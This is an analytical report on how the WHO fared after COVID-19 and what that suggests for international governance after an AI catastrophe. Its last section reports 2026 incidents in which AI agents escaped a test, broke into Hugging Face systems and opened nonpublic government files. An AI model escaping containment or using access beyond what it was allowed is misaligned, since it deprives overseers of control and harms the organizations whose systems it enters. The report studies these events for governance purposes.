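Critics object first to the way the United States obtained these terms. It had just closed USAID and cut more than $800 million of health aid to the seven countries whose agreements Human Rights Watch examined. A government running short of HIV drugs could hardly refuse. American officials seem to have known this. The United States wanted access to minerals in Zambia, and according to a leaked State Department memo, it would achieve its aims there only by showing that it was willing to withdraw support "on a massive scale".

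Some governments refused anyway. In February 2026 Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on a $367 million agreement that a government spokesman called "asymmetrical". Ghana did the same in April. Its president, John Mahama, later called the terms "humiliating" and said they would have given the United States Ghana's pathogen data and medical records and kept Ghana's own regulator from inspecting imported medicines. Namibia also refused. Zambia tried to renegotiate, and by December the text of an agreement between it and the United States was public.

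In Kenya, the High Court in Nairobi temporarily blocked the agreement on 11 December 2025, a week after the signing, until it could hold a full hearing. Opponents objected that the agreement didn't protect private data and that parliament had not examined a clause giving the United States 25 years of access. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because patients and members of parliament in most of the 35 countries have no text to read. American donors also learn little about what their government has bought.

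The third objection, made by Human Rights Watch, is that the agreements weaken developing countries' position in the Geneva negotiations. Gostin says that the United States is undermining the treaty process "by cutting its own deals". Developing countries' main bargaining strength is that drug companies may need their pathogens, but an American company that can get a sample through its own government has less reason to sign a contract with the WHO and give up a share of its production. The problem is especially serious for the Africa Group, which wants countries to control access to their own pathogens, because many of its members have now promised theirs to the United States on other terms.

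It is uncertain how much damage this does. A country may also be able to send the same sample to the WHO, depending on clauses that mostly remain secret. The WHO was already in a poor position to bargain with American companies, because the United States will not join the treaty and companies can often work from a published sequence. Delegates in Geneva seem to take the problem seriously. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, introduced a compilation of the specimen and data clauses from the Nigerian and Zambian agreements in December, during another week of informal talks on PABS. Patnaik thought it would help those following the negotiations.

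Signing may still have been the better choice for an individual health ministry. The treaty offers it a share of products in some future pandemic, while the American money pays for HIV and malaria treatment now. But the United States had paid for such treatment for years without asking for pathogens in return, so these countries are mostly making a new concession to regain part of the funding they had.

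### How China and others responded

No other large economy followed the United States and Argentina out of the WHO. Four months after Trump's order, the remaining members adopted the Pandemic Agreement and agreed to pay higher dues. Tedros kept asking the United States to return, calling its departure "lose-lose" and saying the money was negotiable, but his offer to negotiate had no visible effect.

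China has promised the WHO more money, though far too little to replace American voluntary funding. It also has older ties to Africa, where it built the Africa CDC headquarters and sends thousands of medical workers every year. Gostin expected China to present itself as a supporter of world health in contrast to the United States. Seifudein Adem, a global affairs specialist at Doshisha University in Japan, thought the bilateral agreements gave China an opening to take over leadership gradually. So far China looks more cautious than that, having gained influence inside the WHO at moderate cost without taking on the expensive role that the United States gave up.

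African institutions were divided. The African Union had spent years trying to give the continent a common voice on health, but the United States negotiated with one government at a time. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, spoke of "huge concerns" about data and pathogen sharing, according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says ‘huge concerns’ over data security in US deals* (2026). By then, more than a dozen African governments had signed agreements.

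### Did the pandemic cause the exit?

The American withdrawal order lists COVID-19 first among its reasons for leaving the WHO, and Rubio and Kennedy dedicated the withdrawal to Americans "who died alone in nursing homes". The timing also supports the view that the pandemic led to the withdrawal. In the first three years of his first term, Trump decided to leave the Paris climate agreement, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council, but he did not try to leave the WHO. He gave notice only after the pandemic had begun.

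Yet the pandemic alone cannot explain the departure, because two American governments drew opposite conclusions from it. Biden kept the United States in the WHO and in 2022 proposed giving the organization stronger powers. Trump campaigned in 2024 on a promise to leave, according to *U.S. drops out of WHO in line with Trump's campaign promise* (Sherman, 2026). The WHO's mistakes of early 2020 were the same for both. If Trump had lost in 2024, the United States would almost certainly still be a member.

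The exit was also part of a much wider retreat from international cooperation. Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris agreement on the same day he signed the WHO order. In January 2026 he told his government to leave 66 more international bodies, most of which had nothing to do with health. Rubio and Kennedy said that the WHO, like "many international organizations", had abandoned its mission. An administration with these views might have left the WHO even without a pandemic, and it is hard to think of a reform that would have persuaded it to stay.

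The pandemic therefore seems to have made the WHO an early target, while the 2024 election decided whether the United States would leave. The two causes partly overlap, because anger over lockdowns and vaccine mandates added to the distrust of health authorities that helped bring Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, into government. But the pandemic probably also contributed to Trump's defeat in 2020, which kept the country in the WHO for another five years.

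## What the WHO gained and lost, and competing explanations

By December 2026 the WHO had more rules to administer than before COVID-19, but fewer staff and no American money. The table applies the five measures of an institution's strength to the WHO.

| Measure | Before 2020 | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over states | Recommendations are not binding | Still not binding; the new, higher alarm adds almost no powers | Hardly any |
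| Independent access to information | The WHO "may" tell other states about a danger if a government declines its help; visits need consent | It "should" tell them; visits still need consent | Small gain |
| Secure money | Dues of about 957 million dollars for two years | About 1,065 million expected for 2026–27 | Small gain, mostly lost to inflation |
| Breadth of membership | 194 members, all under the same regulations | The United States gone in practice, Argentina's status unclear, two versions of the regulations | Loss |
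| Exclusive responsibility | Shared with bodies such as Gavi and the World Bank | Shared also with the Pandemic Fund, HERA, a stronger Africa CDC and 35 American bilateral agreements | Loss |

The membership row may improve. Canada, one of the eleven states that had rejected the 2024 amendments, has since accepted them with effect from 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty. Palestine joined the regulations in December 2025. They now have 197 parties, more than 180 of which have accepted the amended version.

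The WHO's finances look worse compared with what governments had planned. Devex's *Don't panic history shows development orgs can survive budget cuts* reports that in 2022 they aimed to raise dues to $2,182 million by 2028–29. The WHO can now expect less than half that amount for 2026–27.

### How long the legal changes took

The next table counts from 30 January 2020, when Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency, and rounds to the nearest month.

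| Result | Time to adoption | Time to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for higher dues | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 11 months (first rise) |
| Shorter timetable for amending the regulations | 2 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |
| 2024 amendments | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not in effect |
| PABS annex | 7 years 4 months at the earliest | Not in effect |

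The quickest formal step of all was the first American notice of withdrawal, which came after five months.

Governments adopted new regulations about two years after the WHO's SARS travel warnings of April 2003, and the regulations took effect two years later. Governments created the contingency fund only nine months after the WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency. Counting from 2003 understates how long the revision of the regulations took, because the Assembly had authorized it in 1995, ten years before governments adopted the new regulations. The 2024 amendments were adopted less than two and a half years after the American proposals that began the process.

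### What research on other crises would predict

Kreuder-Sonnen, who developed the idea of authority leaps, also studied what happens to emergency powers after such leaps. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary of his book for E-International Relations, he calls it a ratchet when governments make the powers permanent and a rollback when they restrict them. The WHO went through both. Governments wrote many of the powers it had used during SARS into the regulations, but a backlash after the 2009 swine flu pandemic led to several restrictions on its authority.

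In his explanation, the outcome depends on which side can argue more convincingly. Supporters of the new powers have the advantage if the crisis still seems serious and the measures seem to have worked, while violations of individual rights help opponents. At the UN Security Council, the practice of making laws for all states survived, but the blacklists of terrorism suspects had to change after courts and human rights groups challenged them. The strongest states wanted to keep both, so their wishes alone cannot explain the difference.

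COVID-19 does not fit this theory well, because the WHO claimed few new powers for governments to confirm or take back. It declared the emergency under the existing rules, and governments imposed the lockdowns. But the theory helps explain why advocates of a stronger WHO persuaded so few people. They had no success like SARS to point to, many citizens associated the WHO with restrictions that their own governments had imposed, and the emergency had ended a year before the Assembly adopted the amendments.

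Debre and Dijkstra (2021) were more hopeful in *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*. They examined the websites of 75 international organizations for March to June 2020 and scored each organization's response from zero to five. Twenty-two organizations did nothing or only issued statements, 35 relied on their existing tasks and tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools. The WHO was in the last group because it had begun to manage medical supply chains with the World Food Programme. Organizations with more staff were more likely to expand. Working in health made no significant difference, nor did having both China and the United States as members, though Debre and Dijkstra call joint membership a crude measure of rivalry.

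They expected these early steps to shape later reforms, and wrote on the LSE COVID-19 blog that the pandemic "did not kill multilateralism, but rather reinvigorated it". The WHO's supply work fits that expectation, since the Pandemic Agreement would turn it into a permanent network. But the study measured activity over four months, which is a poor guide to authority several years later. Large organizations also tend to publish more about what they do, which may exaggerate the effect of staff size. If the effect is real, losing about a quarter of its staff will make it harder for the WHO to take advantage of the next crisis.

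*Good Crises Wasted?*, a newer conference paper by Heerma van Voss and Lenz, predicts that crises hold back an organization's core funding instead of bringing a lasting gain. It tracks the budgets and staff of three global organizations, dealing with health, finance and nuclear safety, from their founding to 2020. Core budgets grew more slowly after crises, and the effect was strongest after three to five years, when it reduced annual growth by one to two percentage points. The paper also compares rich countries' payments to the WHO between 1990 and 2020. Countries with many deaths from an epidemic sharply increased their earmarked gifts, but only for about two years. Heerma van Voss and Lenz conclude that after a crisis governments want solutions but resist giving organizations money to spend freely.

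The paper's data end before the aftermath of COVID-19, so that period is a useful test of its argument. Governments raised compulsory dues twice, four to six years after the pandemic began, which the paper says they avoid doing. The WHO's core budget and staff still shrank, but mainly because one government left, not because of the general reluctance the paper describes. The long series covers only three organizations, so a single large donor's decision can easily shift the average.

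Researchers have only recently begun to compare types of crisis. *VARICRIS*, a project that Germany's main research funder, the DFG, has supported since 2025, starts from the observation that some crises strengthen international organizations and others weaken them. It plans to use news agency reports from 1992 to 2024 to measure how intense and lasting each crisis seemed to the public, and to test whether these perceptions explain the different outcomes.

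### Why the WHO did not gain more

Six explanations are common, and the WHO's earlier crises offer a rough test of them.

| Condition | SARS | Ebola, 2014–16 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments competed for scarce products | No | Little | Yes |
| A powerful state was the source and held the evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Governments blamed the WHO | Few did | Yes | Some did |
| Heads of government took over | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
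| The Assembly worked by consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The United States supported a stronger WHO | Yes | Yes | From 2021 to January 2025 |
| Main result | New legal powers | A fund and an emergency arm | Weak new rules, higher dues, loss of the largest donor |

Three outbreaks are too few to isolate a cause, but they can show that a condition does not always have the effect people attribute to it.

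The conflict over vaccines explains much of the weakness of the new rules, because rich and poor countries each wanted duties that would fall mainly on the other. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026, with a headline that is wrong about the signing), Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says that poorer countries have "very bitter memories" of COVID-19 and want "ironclad guarantees" before they share samples or data. SARS and Ebola fit this explanation, because there was no approved vaccine to fight over and reform came quickly. Indonesia's dispute over bird flu samples fits it less well, because it ended with the WHO gaining contracts with manufacturers. A fight over scarce goods can therefore strengthen the WHO, at least if the companies need something that the poorer countries hold.

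China's role explains why the search for the virus's origin failed, but not why governments gave the WHO so few powers of investigation. SARS also began in China, which withheld information then too, yet the regulations became stronger afterwards. The 2014 Ebola epidemic began in Guinea, which had little power to block a reform, but governments still gave the WHO no right to enter a country uninvited. Governments seem to have guarded access to their own territory in all three crises, whoever was at fault.

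Scholars disagree about how much governments conceded even after SARS. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) trace the present regulations partly to the Secretariat's "unprecedented self-assertion" during the outbreak. Benvenisti (2020) argues that in 2005 governments passed up the chance to give the WHO the tools to manage pandemics and to endorse the approach that had worked against SARS. Each account is right about part of the regulations, because governments legalized the use of unofficial sources and the formal alarm but did not legalize inspection without consent or make the WHO's advice binding.

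Blame has both strengthened and weakened the WHO. Governments gave it money and an emergency programme after Ebola, when critics said it had done too little, but it lost some of its freedom to act after swine flu, when many thought it had done too much. During the COVID-19 pandemic it faced both criticisms. Some governments thought it had been slow and too gentle with China, while many citizens feared that it wanted to impose lockdowns. This may be why the reforms add a higher level of alarm to the regulations but also include a treaty clause that denies the WHO any power over national policy.

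The size of the pandemic also drew in people who had paid little attention to the WHO. After SARS, health officials could settle most of the new regulations among themselves. COVID-19 led presidents and prime ministers to propose a treaty, but it also made the WHO an issue in elections. Europe is the strongest evidence against this explanation. Heads of government took charge there too, but they agreed to borrow 750 billion euros jointly for a recovery fund and gave the European Commission a larger role in health. Moloney and Rhinard (2025), in *Crisis-Induced Institutionalization*, argue that the Commission's responses to the euro crisis had become established and shaped its influence during the pandemic. A large shock can thus centralize authority among governments that already share a budget, a court and binding law, which WHO members have to a much lesser degree.

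Decision-making by consensus explains less than the long negotiations suggest. It was also the usual practice after SARS and Ebola, and the Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. But outvoting the countries that make vaccines would achieve little, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The talks on the annex also don't seem to suffer from bad procedure. Delegates told Ramakrishnan in September 2026 that the mood was calm and that they saw no reason to rush. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that the French co-chair called the November round remarkably constructive, yet it ended without a text. A faster procedure would not change the fact that the governments want different things.

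The loss of American support came too late to explain the weakness of the amended regulations, which governments adopted in June 2024, while the United States was still a member and part of the consensus. The loss does explain most of what happened to the budget, because it cancelled most of the rise in dues. It also explains most of the loss of membership and the new bilateral agreements. But American support did not guarantee new legal powers, since the WHO had that support after Ebola and gained none.

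### The case that the WHO came out stronger

The same record can be read much more favourably. Before the pandemic the Assembly had adopted one treaty in more than 70 years, and since 2005 it had made only a minor change to the regulations. It has now adopted a second treaty and a broad set of amendments that bind most of the world. It adopted the treaty after the WHO's largest donor had announced that it was leaving, and the remaining members agreed to pay higher dues on the day of the adoption.

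Some lawyers also see more authority in the new texts. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, refers to the Director-General's "enlarged powers". He can now make recommendations about vaccines, medicines and other health products, while the older rules mentioned only people, baggage, cargo, vehicles and goods. If vaccines were scarce again, as in 2021, he could publicly advise governments on how to handle them. But the advice would not be binding, and governments have to give the WHO reasons only for measures that significantly interfere with international traffic.

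As this reading holds, COVID-19 produced more law than SARS or Ebola did. It is also fair to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the pandemic. Governments were turning away from international organizations generally in these years, and the WHO might otherwise have had neither the new rules nor the higher dues. But crisis-driven centralization predicts a transfer of authority, which the amount of new law measures poorly. The 2005 regulations, which let the WHO act on reports that a government wanted to suppress, changed its relationship with its members more than anything adopted since 2020. The annex could still bring a comparable change if it gives the WHO an enforceable claim to part of the world's vaccine production.

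### If the 2024 election had gone the other way

Donald Trump won the three states that decided the 2024 American election by less than two percentage points each, so a different result is easy to imagine. Under a president who continued Biden's policy, the WHO could have expected both the full rise in dues and American voluntary contributions. It would probably have kept most of the staff it has lost. Argentina might have stayed too, since it announced its departure about two weeks after Trump's order to leave the WHO. The American health agreements, with their clauses on specimens, would probably not exist in their present form.

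The WHO's legal powers would be almost the same, because the Assembly had adopted the amendments five months before the election. The United States would probably have accepted them, but they would still contain no right of inspection and no penalties. The Pandemic Fund, HERA and a stronger Africa CDC would also exist.

It is less clear that the treaty would have been better. American negotiators' absence probably made agreement easier, so their presence might have delayed the text or weakened it further. The United States might also have stayed outside the finished treaty, as it has with the WHO's tobacco convention, which it signed in 2004 but has never ratified.

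Kavanagh and Sharma, in *The World Health Organization and the Shifting US and Global Political Orders*, would give the election less weight. They attribute the withdrawal to the end of "neoliberal internationalism", the political order on which the WHO had relied for its legitimacy, rather than to Trump's personal politics. If they are right, a different winner in 2024 might only have postponed the exit. Trump's two attempts to leave, and his orders to quit dozens of other bodies, are consistent with their argument. But Biden reversed the first attempt within hours of taking office, so the decision evidently still depended on who was president. Even a postponement to 2029 would have kept American money and experts in the WHO during the Ebola epidemic of 2026 and the negotiations on the annex.

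## What the pandemic implies for an AI catastrophe

No international agency has power over companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or over the governments of the countries where they operate. Many people have proposed creating one. Critics reply that powerful governments would never accept it, and some supporters answer that a disaster would change those governments' minds. The WHO's experience with COVID-19 is a test of that claim.

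### The argument that a disaster would create an agency

The usual model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), academics, companies, governments and public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope, suggested an equivalent for AI in mid-2023. Others have drafted treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an international AI safety agency, one by Tolga Bilge for a safety and cooperation commission, and one by Miotti and Wasil for a UN treaty with its own organization for monitoring, enforcement and research.

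These proposals do not depend on a disaster, but the prospect of one offers an answer to a common criticism, that such an agency would need the leading states to agree about the danger. Critics say that these states agreed about nuclear technology in 1957, when the IAEA was founded, but do not agree about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, mentions a similar contrast with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. If agreement is all that is missing, a catastrophe might produce it, because governments would see that the danger was real and that they could not keep it out alone, and voters would expect them to act.

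The crisis argument seems to be assumed more often than it is worked out, but public figures have used parts of it. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend". The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. Both men wanted governments to act before a catastrophe, but people who make the crisis argument add that governments will believe such warnings only after one.

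The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence that crises centralize international governance than it seems. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA was founded 12 years after Hiroshima, and by then both countries had hydrogen bombs. It gained its main inspection role only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

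Chernobyl is a better precedent. The Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and the government said nothing in public until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. They could move fast because the IAEA already existed and because the convention required them only to share information.

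### What COVID-19 suggests instead

The pandemic gave supporters of a stronger WHO almost all the conditions under which a crisis is supposed to centralize governance. The harm was obvious, experts had predicted it, and reviewers had detailed reforms ready within 18 months. Yet at the end of 2026 the WHO still could not enter a country uninvited or give a government binding orders, and its largest donor had left. If governments would not give more power to an agency they had run together for over 70 years, they may be even less willing to give it to a new agency for AI, a field in which they compete.

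The Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025) says the pandemic at first seemed to strengthen the case for collective action but then exposed how political global health is. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) calls the treaty a possible "cautionary tale" about national self-interest, geopolitical rivalry and fatigue after a crisis. Neither commentary is about AI. Self-interest and rivalry are probably stronger in AI than in health, but fatigue may be weaker. COVID-19 became less frightening as people gained immunity, whereas AI systems would continue to improve after an accident, which could keep the subject in the news.

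In the first months of the pandemic, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which considers a future where AI transforms the economy over several years instead of suddenly. Many people find this reassuring because governments would have time to learn from early problems, heed warnings and agree that the danger is serious. Krakovna argues that governments had the same three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted all three. They had learned from SARS, but that virus behaved differently. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China but mostly did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as "just like the flu".

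Krakovna asks whether governments react in time, not whether they later strengthen a common body, but her point about SARS applies to both questions. The 2003 outbreak led to stronger regulations, yet governments still prepared for the wrong kind of virus. An early AI accident could likewise lead to an agency designed to prevent a repeat, and the next accident could have a different cause. In a later note on the same post, she was slightly more hopeful. She thought governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and that limited AI disasters might therefore make institutions better at responding to warnings, at least those of a familiar kind.

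AI arguably leaves more room for prevention than pandemics do. Nobody can stop every new virus from emerging, but developers choose which AI systems to build, and the faults of a dangerous system may show up years earlier in weaker ones. This difference helps only if governments act before a crisis, and by 2020 they had not carried out most recommendations on pandemic preparedness.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, question whether a central AI agency would be worth having at all. They wrote just before the pandemic and drew mainly on the history of trade and environmental agreements. A single body has more influence than several small ones. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single body also spares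 poorer countries the cost of attending many meetings. But it takes years to set up and may not adapt when the technology changes. If it fails publicly, it can discredit better proposals that come later, and if it survives without achieving much, it "may become a blockade against better efforts".

They also expect a central body to have either strict rules or wide membership, but rarely both. The Pandemic Agreement fits this well, since no government voted against it and it obliges governments to do very little. A disaster would probably worsen this trade-off. Leaders who need to show quick results may settle for a text that everyone can sign, which counts as a success under the crisis argument.

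Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the WHO's experience. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes the WHO and the International Health Regulations as a model for sharing information about AI risks, giving early warning and intervening quickly across borders. The conference is based in China, and the researchers from Beijing and Cambridge who led the work want a framework centred on the United Nations. They praise the WHO system for tracing sources across borders and allocating resources, both of which it largely failed to do in this pandemic. Their table of precedents includes the regulations and the tobacco convention but not the Pandemic Agreement, which was then six months old. They acknowledge that AI governance cannot simply copy other fields, but they judge the WHO by the design of its rules, and its record since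 2020 is less encouraging.

### Where AI differs from a pandemic

The Pandemic Agreement needed the support of nearly 200 governments, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Small groups can negotiate more quickly. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut in the trade round that began in 1986. After an AI disaster, the United States and China could therefore reach an agreement much faster than WHO members did.

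The two governments might not want an agency to accompany their agreement, since they have little need for one if they can settle matters directly. The United States already prefers to deal directly in health, where it has signed specimen agreements with one country at a time. Both powers could still want an agency that mainly restrained other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union backed nuclear inspections in the 1960s partly because these bound countries without nuclear weapons. But a similar AI agency would have little authority over the two countries where an accident is most likely to start. The small number of leading states therefore makes an agreement more likely, but it raises the chances of a strong central agency much less.

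On balance, the lack of an existing AI agency probably makes centralization after a disaster less likely, particularly in the first year or two. The WHO made its largest gains when it could put forward a text its staff had already prepared, and its assembly could adopt rules without waiting for every parliament. AI has no such assembly, though a UN scientific panel and a network of national safety institutes could draft proposals in advance. The lack of an agency would also help reformers in some ways. Nobody could blame an AI counterpart of the WHO or withdraw from it in protest, so reformers would start without the resentment that COVID-19 left behind. Governments also seem to like founding new bodies after a crisis, although they gave the Pandemic Fund and HERA no authority over states.

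National advantage is the clearest obstacle. No country gains from having more of a virus than its neighbours, but many governments expect AI to make them richer and militarily stronger. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. The race for vaccines was the part of the pandemic most like this competition, and the part in which governments cooperated least. Cihon and colleagues write that states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwar.

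A catastrophe could change this calculation if it persuaded leaders that advanced AI endangers the country that owns it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Bengio's warning that "the race threatens every nation". But a frightened government might instead conclude that it needs stronger AI than its rival to defend itself. COVID-19 provides little evidence about which reaction would prevail, because no government saw the virus as an asset.

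Evidence about an AI accident would be even harder to obtain than evidence was in Wuhan, because the developer would have the model, its training records and most of the records of what it did. SARS-CoV-2 spread abroad, so foreign laboratories could study it without China's help. Outsiders would need the developer's help to study a model kept on the company's own computers, although anyone can examine a model that has been published in full. Victims could inspect their own systems to see what happened, but they might not learn why.

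Governments have one advantage, which is that they can order companies on their territory to hand over records. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Other countries would then get information only through the developer's government. A government that wanted to protect an important company or hide a military project could withhold it, much as China withheld data after 2020. A central agency would need its own access to evidence more than the WHO did, but governments have guarded access to their territory after every major outbreak since SARS.

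An AI disaster might also hit only one country. COVID-19 gave every government a reason to negotiate, though it also made them all want vaccines at the same time. If an AI system shut down the hospitals of a single small country, other governments could express sympathy and do little. A great power could demand action from everyone, as the United States did after 11 September 2001, when the Security Council required every state to adopt anti-terrorism laws. That is the best precedent for a disaster in one country leading to binding rules for all. The Council could act because no other permanent member objected, and China might well object if the United States demanded rules after an accident with a Chinese system. The government of the country hit might even mistake the accident for an attack.

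An AI catastrophe has no exact counterpart to vaccine doses, because no scarce product would protect people from an AI system that had gone wrong. This removes one of the main reasons rich and poor countries could not agree on pandemic rules. The nearest equivalent is computing power, the specialized chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November proposed shared regional pools of such chips to give every country a basic supply. Poorer countries might make such a supply a condition for accepting safety rules, just as they refuse to share pathogens without a promise of vaccines.

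Governments have already restricted access to AI, much like the export limits of 2021. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models because of a reported weakness in their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The government acted on a security concern, not a shortage, but countries that rely on American models learned that it could cut them off.

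Monitoring computing power could also make an agency stronger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that developing advanced AI takes hugely expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which are difficult to hide. It is responding to critics of the IAEA comparison, who say that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. An agency that could monitor large data centres would have a way to detect violations, whereas the WHO has no comparable way to detect outbreaks. The agency would still need governments' permission to inspect those centres.

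### Negotiations and the pace of AI

AI could change greatly in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement 64 months after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. At that pace of doubling, task length would double 16 times in 64 months, growing about 65,500-fold. A system that could do one hour's work at the start of that period would be able to do about 33 years of full-time work by the end.

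The table applies the same rate to other negotiations and to Guterres's request at the Barbados summit that governments develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 emergency to the text of the Pandemic Agreement | 64 | 16 | about 65,500 times |
| American proposals to the 2024 amendments | 28 | 7 | 128 times |
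| SARS travel warnings to the 2005 regulations | 25 | 6.25 | about 76 times |
| Guterres's target for an AI framework | 12 | 3 | 8 times |
| Chernobyl to the convention on early notification | 5 | 1.25 | about 2.4 times |

The largest figure should not be taken literally. METR, the research group that developed the measure, considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so the trend may not continue or may become impossible to check. Danger also does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks a system can complete. The result depends heavily on the doubling time as well. If it were seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, the same 64 months would include about nine doublings, or roughly 500-fold growth.

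Even at the slower rate, governments would be writing rules for systems very different from the one that caused the accident. World Internet Conference makes the same point without a calculation, contrasting negotiations that last years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly. The WHO's experience suggests that writing rules around general criteria could partly solve this problem. The 2005 regulations use such criteria instead of a list of diseases, so they applied at once to a virus nobody had seen before. Cihon and colleagues recommend similar flexibility for AI, such as regular renegotiation or rules that expire unless governments renew them.

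The calculation also assumes that AI development would continue at full speed after a catastrophe. Altman told the Security Council that companies had slowed down voluntarily before and would do so again, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Governments could also halt work by national law within days or weeks, as they closed their borders in 2020. A pause would give negotiators more time but ease the pressure on them, and each country would worry about others restarting first.

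### What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents, none of them close to a catastrophe, give a first idea of how governments react. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached external organizations during tests, and in September Australia confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened nonpublic files on a government health statistics site. Biometric Update reported that the UN's scientific panel called the July incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a loss of human control.

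The first official responses were national. An Australian government review found that the agent had not seen any sensitive personal data. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating the leading AI companies, but according to Axios it had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

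On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests for advanced models and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency arrangements, and the French foreign minister asked for an international framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist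 scheme to control" AI.

The American position was the same before the incidents. According to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, a short news summary, Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected international organizations' attempts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". China already supported a larger UN role then. The incidents therefore seem to have made governments more worried about AI without changing their views on who should oversee it.

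After a summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September, the United States and China announced a new, regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

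An incident channel is useful, and the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, is a good precedent. It is also the opposite of centralization, because the information stays with two governments instead of going to an international body. McGuire told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the present relationship allows. The commitment is weaker than what governments accepted after Chernobyl, when they adopted a convention open to all countries.

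On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. Governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported a broader appeal that France organized on 9 November. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and the signatories backed independent testing and better incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring AI models.

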